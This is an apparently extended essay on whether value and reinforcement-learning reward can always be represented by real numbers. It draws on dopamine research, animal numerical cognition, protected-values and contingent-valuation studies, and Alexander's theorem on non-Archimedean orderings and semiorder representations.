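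A value computed with one discount factor doesn't show whether a reward is large and delayed or smaller and immediate. With γ = 0.9 per second, a reward of 10 that is two seconds away has a value of 8.1, the same as an immediate reward of 8.1. With γ = 0.5, the value of the delayed reward is 2.5. The ratio of its two values depends only on the delay, so a brain that has both can work out when the reward will come and then how big it is. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Reward Center Tracks Not Just What, But When Rewards Arrive* applies this idea to rewards minutes away or longer, but the longest delay in the odour task was less than ten seconds. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* describes different time horizons in different parts of the striatum in rats.

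Other differences concern what the neurons respond to. Many react to intense stimuli such as loud noises, and some have a slower response that reflects how risky a reward is. Schultz's review cites studies in which between 11% and 29% of dopamine neurons in awake animals became more active after something unpleasant, such as a puff of air. Some apparent responses to punishment may occur because the warning signal resembles a signal for reward. In one experiment, 65% of neurons reacted to a signal that warned of an air puff when it involved the same sense as the reward signal (both were visual, for example), but only 11% did when one was a sight and the other a sound.

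### Channels are not priorities

None of these findings shows that the brain ranks outcomes lexicographically, with one channel taking strict priority over another. Whether it does depends on how it combines its several channels when it makes a choice, and it can easily combine them into one number.

*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) describes a model made of many small learners, each with its own discount factor. Their combined value is still a real number, but the agent as a whole discounts in a way that no single learner does. For example, if you average a learner with γ = 0.9 per second and one with γ = 0.5, a reward loses 30% of its value over the first second of delay, but only about 10% of its remaining value between the tenth second and the eleventh. People and animals often discount in this way, steeply at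 first and more gently later.

In Dabney and colleagues' code, several numbers represent one reward, but they all describe amounts on a single scale. To show that an animal gives one feature strict priority over a separate one, such as safety over food, experimenters would have to find that no amount of extra food makes it accept slightly less safety. They would also have to show that it chooses the option with more food when safety is equal.

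The dopamine experiments mostly show trade-offs, in which one feature of a reward makes up for another. The neurons Tobler and colleagues recorded responded to a combination of the size and probability of a reward, and those most sensitive to size also tended to be most sensitive to probability. In an experiment that Schultz describes, monkeys' choices showed that they valued a reward 16 seconds away about 75% less than the same reward 2 seconds away. Their dopamine responses to the cues for the rewards fell with delay in a similar way, just as if the rewards were smaller. A real-valued scale describes such trade-offs well. But the rewards were drops of juice, and an animal that trades juice against time might still refuse to trade something more important.

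### Does the brain calculate with real numbers?

A brain must add and subtract quantities to compute a prediction error. Gallistel, Gelman and Cordes argue in *The Cultural and Evolutionary History of the Real Numbers* that animals had a system of arithmetic before language evolved, and that it works with real numbers. Mathematicians began with the counting numbers and built the real numbers from them. Gallistel and colleagues think that in the mind the continuous system came first, and that language picked out the whole numbers from it because words are discrete.

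The evidence begins with the errors animals make in judging time and number. In one experiment, a rat could get food by pressing a lever after a set time, either 20 or 40 seconds. On trials when no food came, the rat pressed around the time it remembered, and the spread of its errors grew in proportion to that time. Rats that had to press a lever a set number of times, from 4 to 24, made the same kind of errors.

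The rats confused nearby numbers, which suggests that the brain stores a number as an amount, like the level of water in a measuring jug, and not as a string of digits. A brain that stored binary digits and sometimes misread one of them would confuse 15 (01111) with 7 (00111) as often as with 14 (01110), and would hardly ever confuse it with 16 (10000).

The brain also seems to represent counts and durations with the same internal quantity. Warren Meck and Russell Church taught rats to press one lever after a two-second noise and another after a four-second noise. They then played sequences of short bursts. The rats chose the two-second lever after about 10 bursts and the four-second lever after about 20, although every sequence lasted much longer than four seconds.

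Gallistel and colleagues also cite experiments in which animals appear to do arithmetic with these quantities:

- Chimpanzees that saw oranges in two places picked the numeral for the total.
- Pigeons subtracted the number of flashes they had already produced from a starting number, and compared the remainder with a fixed alternative.
- Animals that divided their time between two feeding places behaved as if they had multiplied the rate of rewards at each place by the size of the rewards.

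On this view, people have the same system. Volunteers pressed a key a target number of times as fast as they could, saying "the" with each press so that they couldn't count silently. The spread of their errors grew in proportion to the target, as it did in rats. When they counted aloud, their errors were smaller and grew only with the square root of the target.

This is good evidence that animals can do arithmetic with a continuous, noisy quantity, but calling that quantity a real number is a stronger claim. Noise makes √2 indistinguishable from 1.414, so the experiments can't show whether a brain uses real numbers or only fractions. Noise also limits how many levels a brain can tell apart. If two amounts must differ by 15% to be distinguishable, there are only about 100 distinguishable levels between one and a million. Gallistel and colleagues write that animals can add, subtract, multiply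 and divide these quantities without restriction, but experiments with a few dozen lever presses can't establish that.

The multiplication result is the most relevant to non-Archimedean value. If an animal treats twice the rate of reward as making up for half the size, then enough small rewards are worth as much as a large one, as Archimedean value requires, at least over the range the experimenters tested. But a creature that can represent quantities as real numbers need not put everything it cares about on a single real-number scale.

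### What reward corresponds to in people

An engineer chooses the reward function of a reinforcement learning program, but nobody chooses one for a person, so it is unclear what in a person corresponds to it, if anything. In the conference talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that reward plays two roles that are hard to combine. It has to provide the signals that drive learning, so it should be simple enough to be innate. It also has to be what the agent is ultimately trying to get.

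Nativism holds that reward consists of innate signals triggered by things like high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. This fits the learning experiments well. But it implies that people pursue science or love only to get more of these signals, and that the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces them directly, known as wireheading. De Font-Reaulx points out that people regard such behaviour, like compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and that they can resist it when they reflect.

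The goal-based view is that reward is the achievement of whatever a person wants for its own sake, such as proving a famous conjecture or seeing their children flourish. This fits what people say they care about, but nobody is born wanting to prove a conjecture. If people learn such goals, that learning must aim at something other than the goals being learned, yet on this view those goals are what learning aims at. Proving a conjecture also plays a very different role in the mind from the taste of sugar.

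In De Font-Reaulx's view, reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. He compares this to vision, where the brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away something is, not to estimate anything about the retina. Pressing the wireheading button would then be like creating an optical illusion for yourself, and you could disregard the signal once you knew where it came from. Reasoning can also change a value directly. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories.

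If he is right, this is another reason why a maximum signal doesn't imply a maximum value. But saturation would still matter for learning. According to De Font-Reaulx, ordinary temporal-difference learning arrives at the correct values if the signal is right on average. This condition fails if, for example, basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. It also fails if something's basic value is higher than the signal's maximum, because the signal's average can't exceed that maximum. The person would have to learn about that value in some other way, such as by reasoning.

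But his definition may reintroduce a limit on basic value. It describes basic value as a scalar (a single number) that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. A person's motivation has a maximum, so if the proportion is fixed, basic value has one too. To avoid this, the proportion would have to change with the person's options, much as dopamine neurons adjust to the rewards available. By defining basic value as a single number, the account also assumes, without giving an independent reason, that everything a person cares about fits on one scale.

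## What people's choices show about limits on value

The sceptic who thought that human utility must be bounded argued from behaviour as well as neurology, since people react about equally to very different numbers of victims. Other behaviour seems to support the opposite conclusion. Many people say that no benefit could justify cutting down an old-growth forest, as if the forest had infinite value or took strict priority over everything else.

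### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Economists often put a price on things that nobody buys or sells, such as wildlife, by asking people in a survey how much they would pay for them, a method called contingent valuation. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues tested the method on migratory waterfowl in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (2010, essentially a reprint of a 1992 monograph). They asked one group of people what they would pay to save 2,000 birds from dying in oil ponds, a second group about 20,000 birds, and a third about 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

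If these answers measured how much people valued the birds, the value would level off very early. A curve of the form n/(n + c), scaled to fit the first and last answers, has a ceiling of about $88 and reaches half of that at roughly 200 birds. It is hard to believe that someone who would pay $80 to save the first 2,000 birds would, after saving 200,000, pay only about 4 cents to save 200,000 more. *Contingent Valuation*, an overview of the method, describes the same complaint from critics. Diminishing returns seem too weak to explain why people would pay $25 to protect one lake but only $28 to protect 200 (the figures are illustrative).

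In *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, Baron and Greene (1996) ran 11 experiments to explain why the amount people say they would pay for a public good often depends little on its quantity. The results generally did not fit the ideas that people treat the payment question as a request for a contribution, pay for the warm glow of taking part, or have a fixed budget for such causes. Instead, people seemed to respond to the type of good, which stands out in the question, and to neglect the quantity. In *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, Baron (1997) adds that these judgments often follow a general sense of importance and change with things that should not matter, such as what the good costs to provide.

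On this explanation, both the person who hears about 2,000 birds and the person who hears about 200,000 are really answering the question "How important are waterfowl?" Each group in the bird survey considered only one number, so nobody could compare it with another, which can make a difference. Bartels (2008) found that people's approval of decisions to cause harm was influenced by moral rules and thinking style when they judged a decision in isolation, but by the total harm when they judged both options together. The flat answers about birds are therefore weak evidence that anyone's utility is bounded.

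### Mill's higher pleasures

Mill's claim that some pleasures outweigh any quantity of others also relies on the choices of people who know both kinds well. Alexander lists this claim only among his speculative examples of non-Archimedean value.

But Mill's words are also consistent with both pleasures having finite value. He compares the higher pleasure with any quantity of the lower one "which their nature is capable of", and a person can enjoy only so many good meals in a lifetime. Suppose a lifetime of music is worth 1,000 and all the good meals a person could eat are worth 900. Nobody with these values would give up music for any possible quantity of meals, even though both values are ordinary real numbers and enough meals would outweigh the music if a person could eat them. To find out which reading is right, one would have to ask Mill's judges whether they would accept a tiny risk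 of losing music in return for many more good meals.

### Values that people refuse to trade

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people refuse to trade for other things, particularly money. They proposed that such values express absolute rules about actions, not judgments about consequences. If so, people who hold them should think a small violation is as bad as a large one and care especially about their own part in it. They should also feel a moral obligation, get angry when someone suggests a trade-off, and deny that trade-offs are necessary. In five studies, each of these reactions was more common among people who refused to trade.

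In one question that Lim and Baron describe, you can buy a share in a company that does something you object to. If you don't buy it, somebody else will, and your decision does not affect the price. Refusing protects nothing, but people with protected values still tend to think buying is wrong. Lim and Baron found the same general pattern of reactions among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, and did not think posturing or strong feelings alone explained it.

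This pattern does not fit a lexicographic ordering of outcomes. Someone who ranked forests strictly first would care a great deal about how many survived, and would destroy one to save ten. People with protected values tend to do neither, and often say that destroying a small forest is just as bad as destroying a large one. In three experiments reported in *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron also found that these people are especially reluctant to cause harm by acting, compared with letting it happen. "Never cut down a forest" is therefore more like a rule than an infinite value for forests.

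The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues describe sacred values as ones that a community treats as having "infinite and transcendental significance". Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues report that when Tetlock's group presented proposals to trade such values for money, people responded with outrage and "moral cleansing", doing something to reaffirm the value. According to *What's bad is easy*, people typically treat a trade-off as taboo when someone asks them to express something like freedom in an unfamiliar unit like dollars. Their outrage may therefore be at the use of money, and if so, it does not show how they would trade freedom against safety or other people's lives.

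### What people would not sell for $100

In *The price of your soul* (2012), Berns, Bell and colleagues offered 43 adults real money to sign statements they had rejected. The participants first chose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs, some trivial ("You are a Pepsi drinker") and some grave ("You are willing to kill an innocent human being"). Later they could put any of their choices up for sale by naming a price from $1 to $100. They rolled dice to set the offer, and if the offer was higher than their price, they got the money but had to sign a document containing the opposite statement. They could also refuse to sell, which Berns and colleagues took as the sign of a sacred value. On average, participants put 58.6% of their answers up for sale.

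Of these participants, 32 had read the statements in a brain scanner before they knew about the auction. The left temporoparietal junction and left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex were more active for statements that people later refused to sell. Earlier research had linked these brain regions to judging right and wrong and to retrieving rules. If sacred values were very high utilities, they should have produced the strongest activity in the regions that calculate utility, but they did not. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules, which agrees with Baron and Spranca's theory.

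The refusals are weaker evidence than they look. Each participant's payment was the average over all 62 items, so selling one more answer for the full $100 added only about $1.61. Berns and colleagues admit that $100 may not have been enough for some answers, and that this could be true of any sum. They still think a higher limit would have made little difference, because the closer a price was to $100, the fewer people named it. But someone whose price was $10,000 would probably have refused, just like someone who had no price.

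A later brain-scanning experiment, *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, studied supporters of an Al Qaeda associate. They rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values. Several regions, including part of the prefrontal cortex, were less active when they considered the sacred values. The 2026 review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* considers this consistent with people weighing costs and benefits less, but warns against generalising from people chosen for their extreme views.

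### Refusals and small risks

Someone who maximises expected utility and regards a loss as infinitely bad should refuse a one-in-ten-million risk of it as firmly as a certain loss. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) tested whether people do this.

Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine being officials who must decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. In one version, the wheat would halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries but might drive a wild plant to extinction. In another, it might kill one in every million people who ate it. The participants rated their approval at several probabilities of harm and benefit, then chose from a list of statements about the same case. If they said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then, Baron and Leshner counted this as a protected value. The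 table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Probability of harm | Without a protected value | With a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% |

People with protected values approved less often, but like everyone else, they were more willing when the risk was smaller. In another experiment, with 52 people, Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence (such as one extinct species) to 125. People were more willing to accept smaller amounts of harm, even when they had a protected value. They accepted a one-in-ten-million risk of a single occurrence more than half the time.

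Thinking of exceptions also weakened some refusals, and Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". When they asked people to imagine benefits that might justify an action, the share of actions treated as protected values fell from 48% to 34%. For actions the same people did not reconsider, the share hardly changed (46% before and 47% after).

Some participants may have treated the smallest risks as zero, as Baron and Leshner acknowledge. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that this is sometimes reasonable, because evidence about very unlikely events is often too coarse to support an exact probability. But that defence does not fit this experiment well, because participants were told to imagine that the probabilities came from the most objective source possible. Rounding down is also risky as a policy, since someone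 who ignores a one-in-ten-million risk ten million times has about a 63% chance of causing the harm at least once.

In the other 57% of cases in the first row, people with protected values did not approve the wheat even at the smallest risk. These cases are consistent with infinite value, but there is a more ordinary explanation. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a risk arouses strong emotions, people's concern hardly changes with its probability, and he cites experiments involving electric shocks and arsenic.

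A person can also refuse every trade under certainty and still accept small risks without valuing anything infinitely. Suppose that losing a species has a disutility of 100, while the benefits of the wheat, however large, can never be worth more than 10. Then no benefit justifies certain extinction. But a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction has an expected disutility of only 0.1, so a benefit worth 1 justifies that risk. Baron and Leshner mention this exception briefly. An answer that seems to show infinite value for one thing can therefore result from a limit on the value of everything else.

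### What a finite number of choices can show

Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount, and let w be the amount that would exactly make up for losing a forest. If this person refuses m dollars to accept a probability p of losing the forest, then p × w is greater than m, so w is greater than m/p. For example, if they refuse $1 million to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk, w is more than $1 billion.

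An experimenter can record only finitely many refusals, and one of them must have the largest m/p. Any finite w above that number is consistent with all of them, so refusals can never show that w is infinite. A single acceptance rules out an infinite w by setting a finite upper limit, assuming that the person did not round the risk down to zero. For example, if the person accepts $1 million for the one-in-a-thousand risk, w is at most $1 billion.

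An experimenter can test for a bound by keeping the probability fixed and increasing the prize. If a person values n years of life at n/(n + 1), one certain year is worth 0.5 to them, and a 50% chance of n years is always worth less than that. They will refuse the gamble however many years it offers. Someone who values n years at n will accept it whenever it offers more than two years. The table describes what an experimenter would have to see and why the evidence is always incomplete.

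| Kind of value | Choices that would support it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | At some fixed odds, the person keeps a sure good and refuses to gamble it for any prize, however large | An even larger prize |
| Unbounded but Archimedean | At any fixed odds, the person gambles once the prize is large enough | Longer odds |
| Strict priority for one good | The person accepts no risk to it, however small, for any amount of a lesser good, but takes more of the lesser good when the risk is equal | A smaller risk or a larger amount |

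None of the experiments above comes close to the pattern in the last row. The smallest risk Baron and Leshner used was one in ten million, and the people with protected values often accepted it.

### Suffering without a number

Aaron, a writer and podcast host, argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that some suffering may be too bad for any real number to measure. He questions a common assumption about total utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much well-being as possible, minus suffering. People usually assume that every experience has a finite value, such as −2 for a papercut and −2 billion for a week of torture, so enough happiness can make up for any suffering. Aaron knows of no argument for this assumption. He suggests that states of the world might be ranked from worse to better without each having an amount of value.

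He grants that any such order has a utility function, but he does not need to, because no real-valued function can represent the lexicographic ordering of the plane. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports the assumption he questions, but it depends on the continuity axiom. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering has a reason to reject that axiom.

Aaron's main evidence is that he would refuse an imaginary genie's offer of as much happiness as he likes, for as long as he likes, if he also had to live the life of every factory-farmed animal. He thinks a perfectly rational being would refuse too. He traces this intuition partly to a backpacking trip on which he was very hungry for five days and noticed that he could not normally appreciate how bad such suffering is. Daniel Filan, who debated him on his podcast, objected that this doesn't show that happiness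 could never make up for such suffering, and Aaron agreed.

Filan's most serious objection is that he would accept a small enough chance of any suffering for a large enough chance of great pleasure. He says people do something similar when they go to the beach even though there might be a shark. Aaron replied that staying at home might not be any safer. But Aaron's own intuition changed as Filan lowered the chance of suffering. He would refuse a 1% chance, was about evenly split at one in a million, and at one in 100 trillion felt that the suffering was not going to happen. If he is truly indifferent at one in a million, then by the usual calculation the suffering is about a million times as bad as the pleasure is good, which is a finite ratio.

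Aaron's best reply is that he may be rounding the tiny chance down to zero. He trusts his intuition more about a similar case in which one person certainly suffers and 100 trillion people are happy. Filan thinks people are more likely to be rational about gambles, because they make such choices all the time. The bird survey also casts doubt on Aaron's preferred case. If people give nearly the same answer for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, their intuitions about 100 trillion people are unlikely to be reliable. But intuitions about a chance of one in 100 trillion may be no more reliable.

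Aaron's view also has an implication that doesn't depend on imagining such numbers. If no happiness can make up for extreme suffering, and small risks of it count, then someone who could no longer help others should give up all future happiness to avoid even the slightest risk of such suffering. Aaron admits that this counts against his argument and says he would not act on it.

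## The proof that real numbers cannot measure every ordering

Even if nobody has ever valued anything infinitely, some tasks could still have a structure of value that does not fit the real numbers. Alexander's argument in *The Archimedean trap* relies on a theorem about such structures. The theorem is correct, but it depends on a strict definition of measurement. Under a looser definition, real numbers can score all the theories in his main example in the right order.

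### Steps instead of copies

The usual form of the Archimedean property involves adding up copies of an amount. That makes no sense for things that can't be added, such as the beauty of songs, so Alexander restates the property in terms of steps.

If the smallest difference that matters is a positive number r, then x is "significantly less" than y when x ≤ y − r. With r = 1, the number 3 is significantly less than 4 but not than 3.5. The generalised Archimedean property is that, for any endless sequence of real numbers x₀, x₁, x₂, … in which each number is significantly less than the next, every real number y is significantly less than some xᵢ. In other words, a sequence that rises by at least r at every step eventually passes any number.

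The proof uses the completeness of the real numbers, which means that if a sequence of real numbers has an upper bound (a number at least as large as every member), then it has a smallest one, called the least upper bound.

1. Suppose the generalised property fails. Then there is a y that is not significantly less than any xᵢ, so every xᵢ is below y + r.
2. The sequence therefore has an upper bound, so it has a least upper bound. Call it z.
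3. Since z − r is smaller than z, it is not an upper bound, and some xᵢ must be greater than z − r.
4. The next number in the sequence is at least r larger than this xᵢ, so it is greater than z. But z is an upper bound, which is a contradiction.

The usual property follows if you take the sequence 0, r, 2r, 3r and so on. Fractions and whole numbers also have the generalised property, because they are real numbers.

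### Measuring with a fixed gap

The same idea applies to any collection, such as songs or theories, with a relation "significantly less than", written x ≪ y. Alexander calls such a collection Archimedean if, for every endless sequence x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … and every item y, some xᵢ satisfies y ≪ xᵢ. The collection is non-Archimedean if some endless sequence of this kind never gets significantly above some item y.

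A function f that gives each item a real number "accurately measures" the collection if there is a fixed gap r > 0 such that

x ≪ y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y) − r.

So the scores of two items must differ by at least r if one item is significantly less than the other, and by less than r otherwise.

No real-valued function can accurately measure a non-Archimedean collection. Suppose f did, and take an endless sequence x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … that never gets significantly above y. Its scores rise by at least r at every step, so by the generalised Archimedean property some xᵢ scores at least r more than y. Accurate measurement then requires y ≪ xᵢ, which contradicts the choice of y. For example, if r is 0.1, x₀ scores 0 and y scores 1,000, then x₁₀₀₀₁ scores at least 1,000.1, so y must be significantly less than x₁₀₀₀₁.

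The proof applies to the example of the robotic surgeon after a small change. The definition mentions only rising sequences, but the ever-worse blunders form an endless falling sequence with the patient's death below it. Ranking the outcomes by how severely they should be punished makes the sequence rise, with death above it.

### Theories that prove one another consistent

Alexander's firmest example comes from logic. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A theory is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms, and logicians can express "this theory is consistent" as a statement about whole numbers by giving every formula and proof a code number. Kurt Gödel proved that if a theory is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a computer can list, it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding a statement of its consistency as a new axiom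 therefore gives a stronger theory. The example uses these theories:

- x₀ is Peano arithmetic.
- x₁ is x₀ with the extra axiom that x₀ is consistent.
- x₂ is x₁ with the extra axiom that x₁ is consistent, and so on without end.
- y is Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom that x₀, x₁, x₂ and all the rest are consistent when taken together.

One theory is significantly weaker than another if the second proves the first consistent. By construction, each xᵢ is significantly weaker than the next. Each is also significantly weaker than y, because a contradiction in any one of them would be a contradiction in their union.

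But no xᵢ can prove that y is consistent. If xᵢ contained a contradiction, y could prove that it did, by checking the derivation line by line. Since y also proves that xᵢ is consistent, y would then be inconsistent too. So if xᵢ proved that y is consistent, it would also prove its own consistency, which it can't do. The sequence therefore never gets above y, the theories are non-Archimedean, and no real-valued function accurately measures their strength.

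The running times of computer programs have the same structure. Suppose one program takes n steps on an input of size n, another takes n², another n³, and so on, while one more program takes 2ⁿ. The 2ⁿ program is eventually slower than each of the others, though it only becomes permanently slower than the n¹⁰ program when n reaches 59.

Alexander starts with music because it is easier to picture. In his musical task, an agent plays piano keys, then stands and bows, and receives applause according to the beauty of the song. But a sceptic can deny that musical beauty is objective, or that there is an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last, and another song more beautiful than all of them. In the version with theories, where an inconsistent theory earns tomatoes instead of applause, a sceptic can deny the ordering only by denying a theorem or by doubting that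 Peano arithmetic and the theories built on it are consistent.

One objection is that no computer program can judge the strength of every theory. Alexander suggests requiring the agent to prove, in standard set theory, that its theory is consistent. This proof settles whether to throw tomatoes, but whoever sets the applause must still compare strengths, and no general procedure can decide whether one theory proves another consistent. A simpler fix is to accept only theories from the list above. This makes the task easy to judge, but the agent then only has to choose between y and a whole number i.

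### From measurement to learning

Alexander concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to AGI. This conclusion requires two premises besides the theorem. The first is that real-valued rewards will mislead an agent on a non-Archimedean task, and the second is that an AGI could at least understand and attempt such a task.

An earlier preprint made the stronger claim that traditional reinforcement learning "cannot lead to AGI". Both versions contain the same theorem, but the later version's "probably" is more accurate, because the theorem is about scores and any conclusion about agents that learn from them needs further argument.

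Alexander admits that the task with theories is contrived, but replies that contrived examples are normal in mathematics. The proof that no program can always tell whether other programs will halt also depends on a program that nobody would write for any other purpose. This is a good defence of the theorem, since one contrived counterexample is enough to refute the claim that real numbers can accurately measure everything. It is less helpful for the claim about AGI, because an agent might understand a task without having learned from a reward that accurately measures it, as human mathematicians apparently do.

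It is also unclear that a real-valued reward must mislead the agent. That depends on why accurate measurement requires a fixed gap.

### Without the fixed gap

Suppose the theory xᵢ scores 1 − 2^(−i) and y scores 1.

| Theory | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁₀ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | about 0.999 | 1 |

These scores rank every pair of theories correctly. An agent that types one theory and wants the highest score will always choose a stronger theory over a weaker one, and y over all the others. The scores fail Alexander's test only because the gaps between them eventually shrink below any r.

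The fractions 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … show why the word "significantly" matters. Each is less than the next, and all are less than 1. If every difference counted as significant, the fractions would be a non-Archimedean collection that no real-valued function could accurately measure, even though they are already real numbers.

Alexander points out that any real-valued scores that keep the order must level off as the sequence goes on, so even tiny measurement errors will eventually outweigh the differences between scores. He suggests that, if human intelligence is non-Archimedean, this might help explain why tests of different mental abilities correlate less among highly intelligent people.

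His point about errors is a problem for a learner with noisy rewards, because halving the difference between two average rewards roughly quadruples the number of observations needed to tell which is higher. The gap between x₁₀ and x₁₁ is 1,024 times smaller than the gap between x₀ and x₁, so it takes about a million times as many observations to detect. If the gaps were all the same size, every step would be equally easy to detect.

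The work needed for each step can also justify a fixed gap between scores. Suppose the agent can move from any xᵢ to the next by doing extra work, which carries a penalty of 0.01. Going from x₅ to x₆ adds about 0.016 to the score, but going from x₆ to x₇ adds only about 0.008, so the agent stops at x₆. If the designer wants every further step to be worth the work, each score must exceed the one before by more than 0.01. The scores then rise without limit, leaving no real number for y. But Gödel's theorem shows only that each theory is stronger than the last, not that each step is worth a fixed amount of work.

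### Sugar in coffee

Economists and psychologists had studied scores with a fixed gap long before anyone applied them to rewards. In R. Duncan Luce's 1956 example, someone can't taste the difference between two cups of coffee with nearly the same amount of sugar, but a long enough row of cups, each a little sweeter than the last, goes from bitter to sickly sweet. Luce called an ordering with such a threshold a semiorder.

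*Unit representation of semiorders I* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2021) recounts two later results. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes showed in 1958 that scores with a fixed gap exist for every semiorder with finitely many items. This does not extend to every infinite collection, because some contain an endless sequence of strict preferences that stays between two items, which is incompatible with a fixed gap. Kenneth Manders proved in 1981 that if the items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the scores exist whenever there is no such sequence.

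Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial representations of orderings*, call an ordering "regular with respect to sequences" if no endless rising sequence has anything above it and no endless falling sequence has anything below it. This definition covers both the theories and the surgeon's blunders. They describe regularity as a well-known requirement for scores with a fixed gap. Alexander's theorem is therefore close to an established result, and the new part of his argument is the conclusion he draws from it about reinforcement learning.

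The coffee example also shows why anyone would want a fixed gap. Neighbouring cups taste the same, but the first and last do not, so "tastes the same" can't simply mean "has the same score". *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds* (Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet, 2006) explains that the gap has to be positive only when a semiorder contains a pattern like this. The theories x₀, x₁, x₂, … and y don't form such a pattern, because each is significantly weaker or stronger than every other, so their ordering alone gives no reason to require a gap.

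A fixed gap can make accurate measurement impossible even with only four items. Suppose there are three songs, each significantly more beautiful than the one before, and a poem that is neither significantly more nor significantly less beautiful than any of them. The scores of the first and third songs must be at least 2r apart. But the poem's score must be less than r from each of those scores, so the two songs must also be less than 2r apart. *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders* (Estevan, 2020) lists two conditions for a semiorder, and this example violates the one requiring that if x is below y and y is below z, any other item is above x or below z. Replacing the real numbers with hyperreal or surreal ones would not help, since the same arithmetic applies to them.

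### Which orderings fit into the real numbers

If the scores only have to preserve the order, the real numbers can represent far more. A set is countable if its members can be put in a list and numbered with whole numbers. Aleskerov and colleagues give a simple proof that real-valued scores can preserve any complete, tie-free ranking of a countable set.

The items can be listed as z₁, z₂, z₃, … in any order, regardless of rank. An item's score is the sum of 1/2ⁱ for every zᵢ that ranks below it. For example, if the list is y, x₀, x₁, x₂, …, then y adds 1/2 to the score of each item ranked above it, x₀ adds 1/4, x₁ adds 1/8, and so on.

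- Nothing ranks below x₀, so it scores 0.
- Only x₀ ranks below x₁, so x₁ scores 1/4.
- Both x₀ and x₁ rank below x₂, which scores 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.
- Everything except y itself ranks below y, which scores 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

These are half the scores in the earlier table. The method always works because a higher item is above both the lower item and everything the lower item is above, so its total is larger, and no total can exceed 1.

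This covers everything that an agent can type. A typed theory is a finite string of characters, and anyone can list all such strings by length and then alphabetically. The same is true of songs made of finitely many presses of piano keys. Some theories may be impossible to rank against each other, but Aleskerov and colleagues show that if a relation on a countable set has no cycles, there are real-valued scores that put x above y whenever the relation does. The scores may also put one of two unranked items above the other.

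Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued scores preserve the lexicographic ordering of pairs of real numbers. Aleskerov and colleagues use a version in which the second entry can only be 0 or 1, so a single yes-or-no tie-breaker is enough to rule out such scores. If the first entry in that version must be a rational number, however, the pairs are countable and real-valued scores can preserve their ordering.

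| Ordering | Scores that preserve the order | Scores with a fixed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, each significantly less than the next | Yes | Yes |
| The theories x₀, x₁, x₂, … and y | Yes | No |
| Pairs of a fraction and a 0 or 1, ranked lexicographically | Yes | No |
| Pairs of a real number and a 0 or 1, ranked lexicographically | No | No |

(In the last two rows, any difference in rank counts as significant.)

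Debreu's example is thus a stronger objection to real-valued rewards than the theories are, but it needs more distinct outcomes than any agent could type out. It applies to an idealised task in which outcomes can vary continuously, such as one where safety is an exact probability.

### What order alone loses

Reinforcement learning compares rewards, but it also adds them up over time and averages them over chance. Scores that preserve only the order can give bad results when they are added or averaged. In the table of theories, x₁ scores 0.5, x₂ scores 0.75 and y scores 1. An agent that types x₁ twice therefore collects as much as one that types y once, and an agent that types x₂ twice collects more, at 1.5.

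Choosing different scores will not solve the problem. If x₁ has any positive score, the total score of enough copies of x₁ will exceed the score of y, by the Archimedean property. Subtracting 1 from every score prevents this, because y then scores 0 and x₁ scores −0.5, and negative scores cannot add up to 0. But the agent then loses reward for every weaker theory it types, and does as well by typing nothing as by typing y.

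Aleskerov and colleagues point out that any other scores that preserve the order represent a ranking equally well. In this table, for example, y scores 1 and failing to produce y scores 0. Raising the score of y to 100 leaves the ranking of the theories unchanged, but it changes what an agent will do when it adds or averages rewards.

| Choice | If y scores 1 | If y scores 100 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ twice, or y once | Equal | y |
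| x₁ two hundred times, or y once | x₁ | Equal |
| x₅ for certain, or a 90% chance of y | x₅ | y |
| x₅ for certain, or a 0.5% chance of y | x₅ | x₅ |

Logic shows that y is stronger than x₁, but it does not determine whether two hundred copies of x₁ deserve a greater reward than y, or how much risk of failure is worth taking for y. Someone has to specify these preferences as part of the task. If the designer is willing to trade many weak theories for a strong one, ordinary real-valued rewards may describe the task well.

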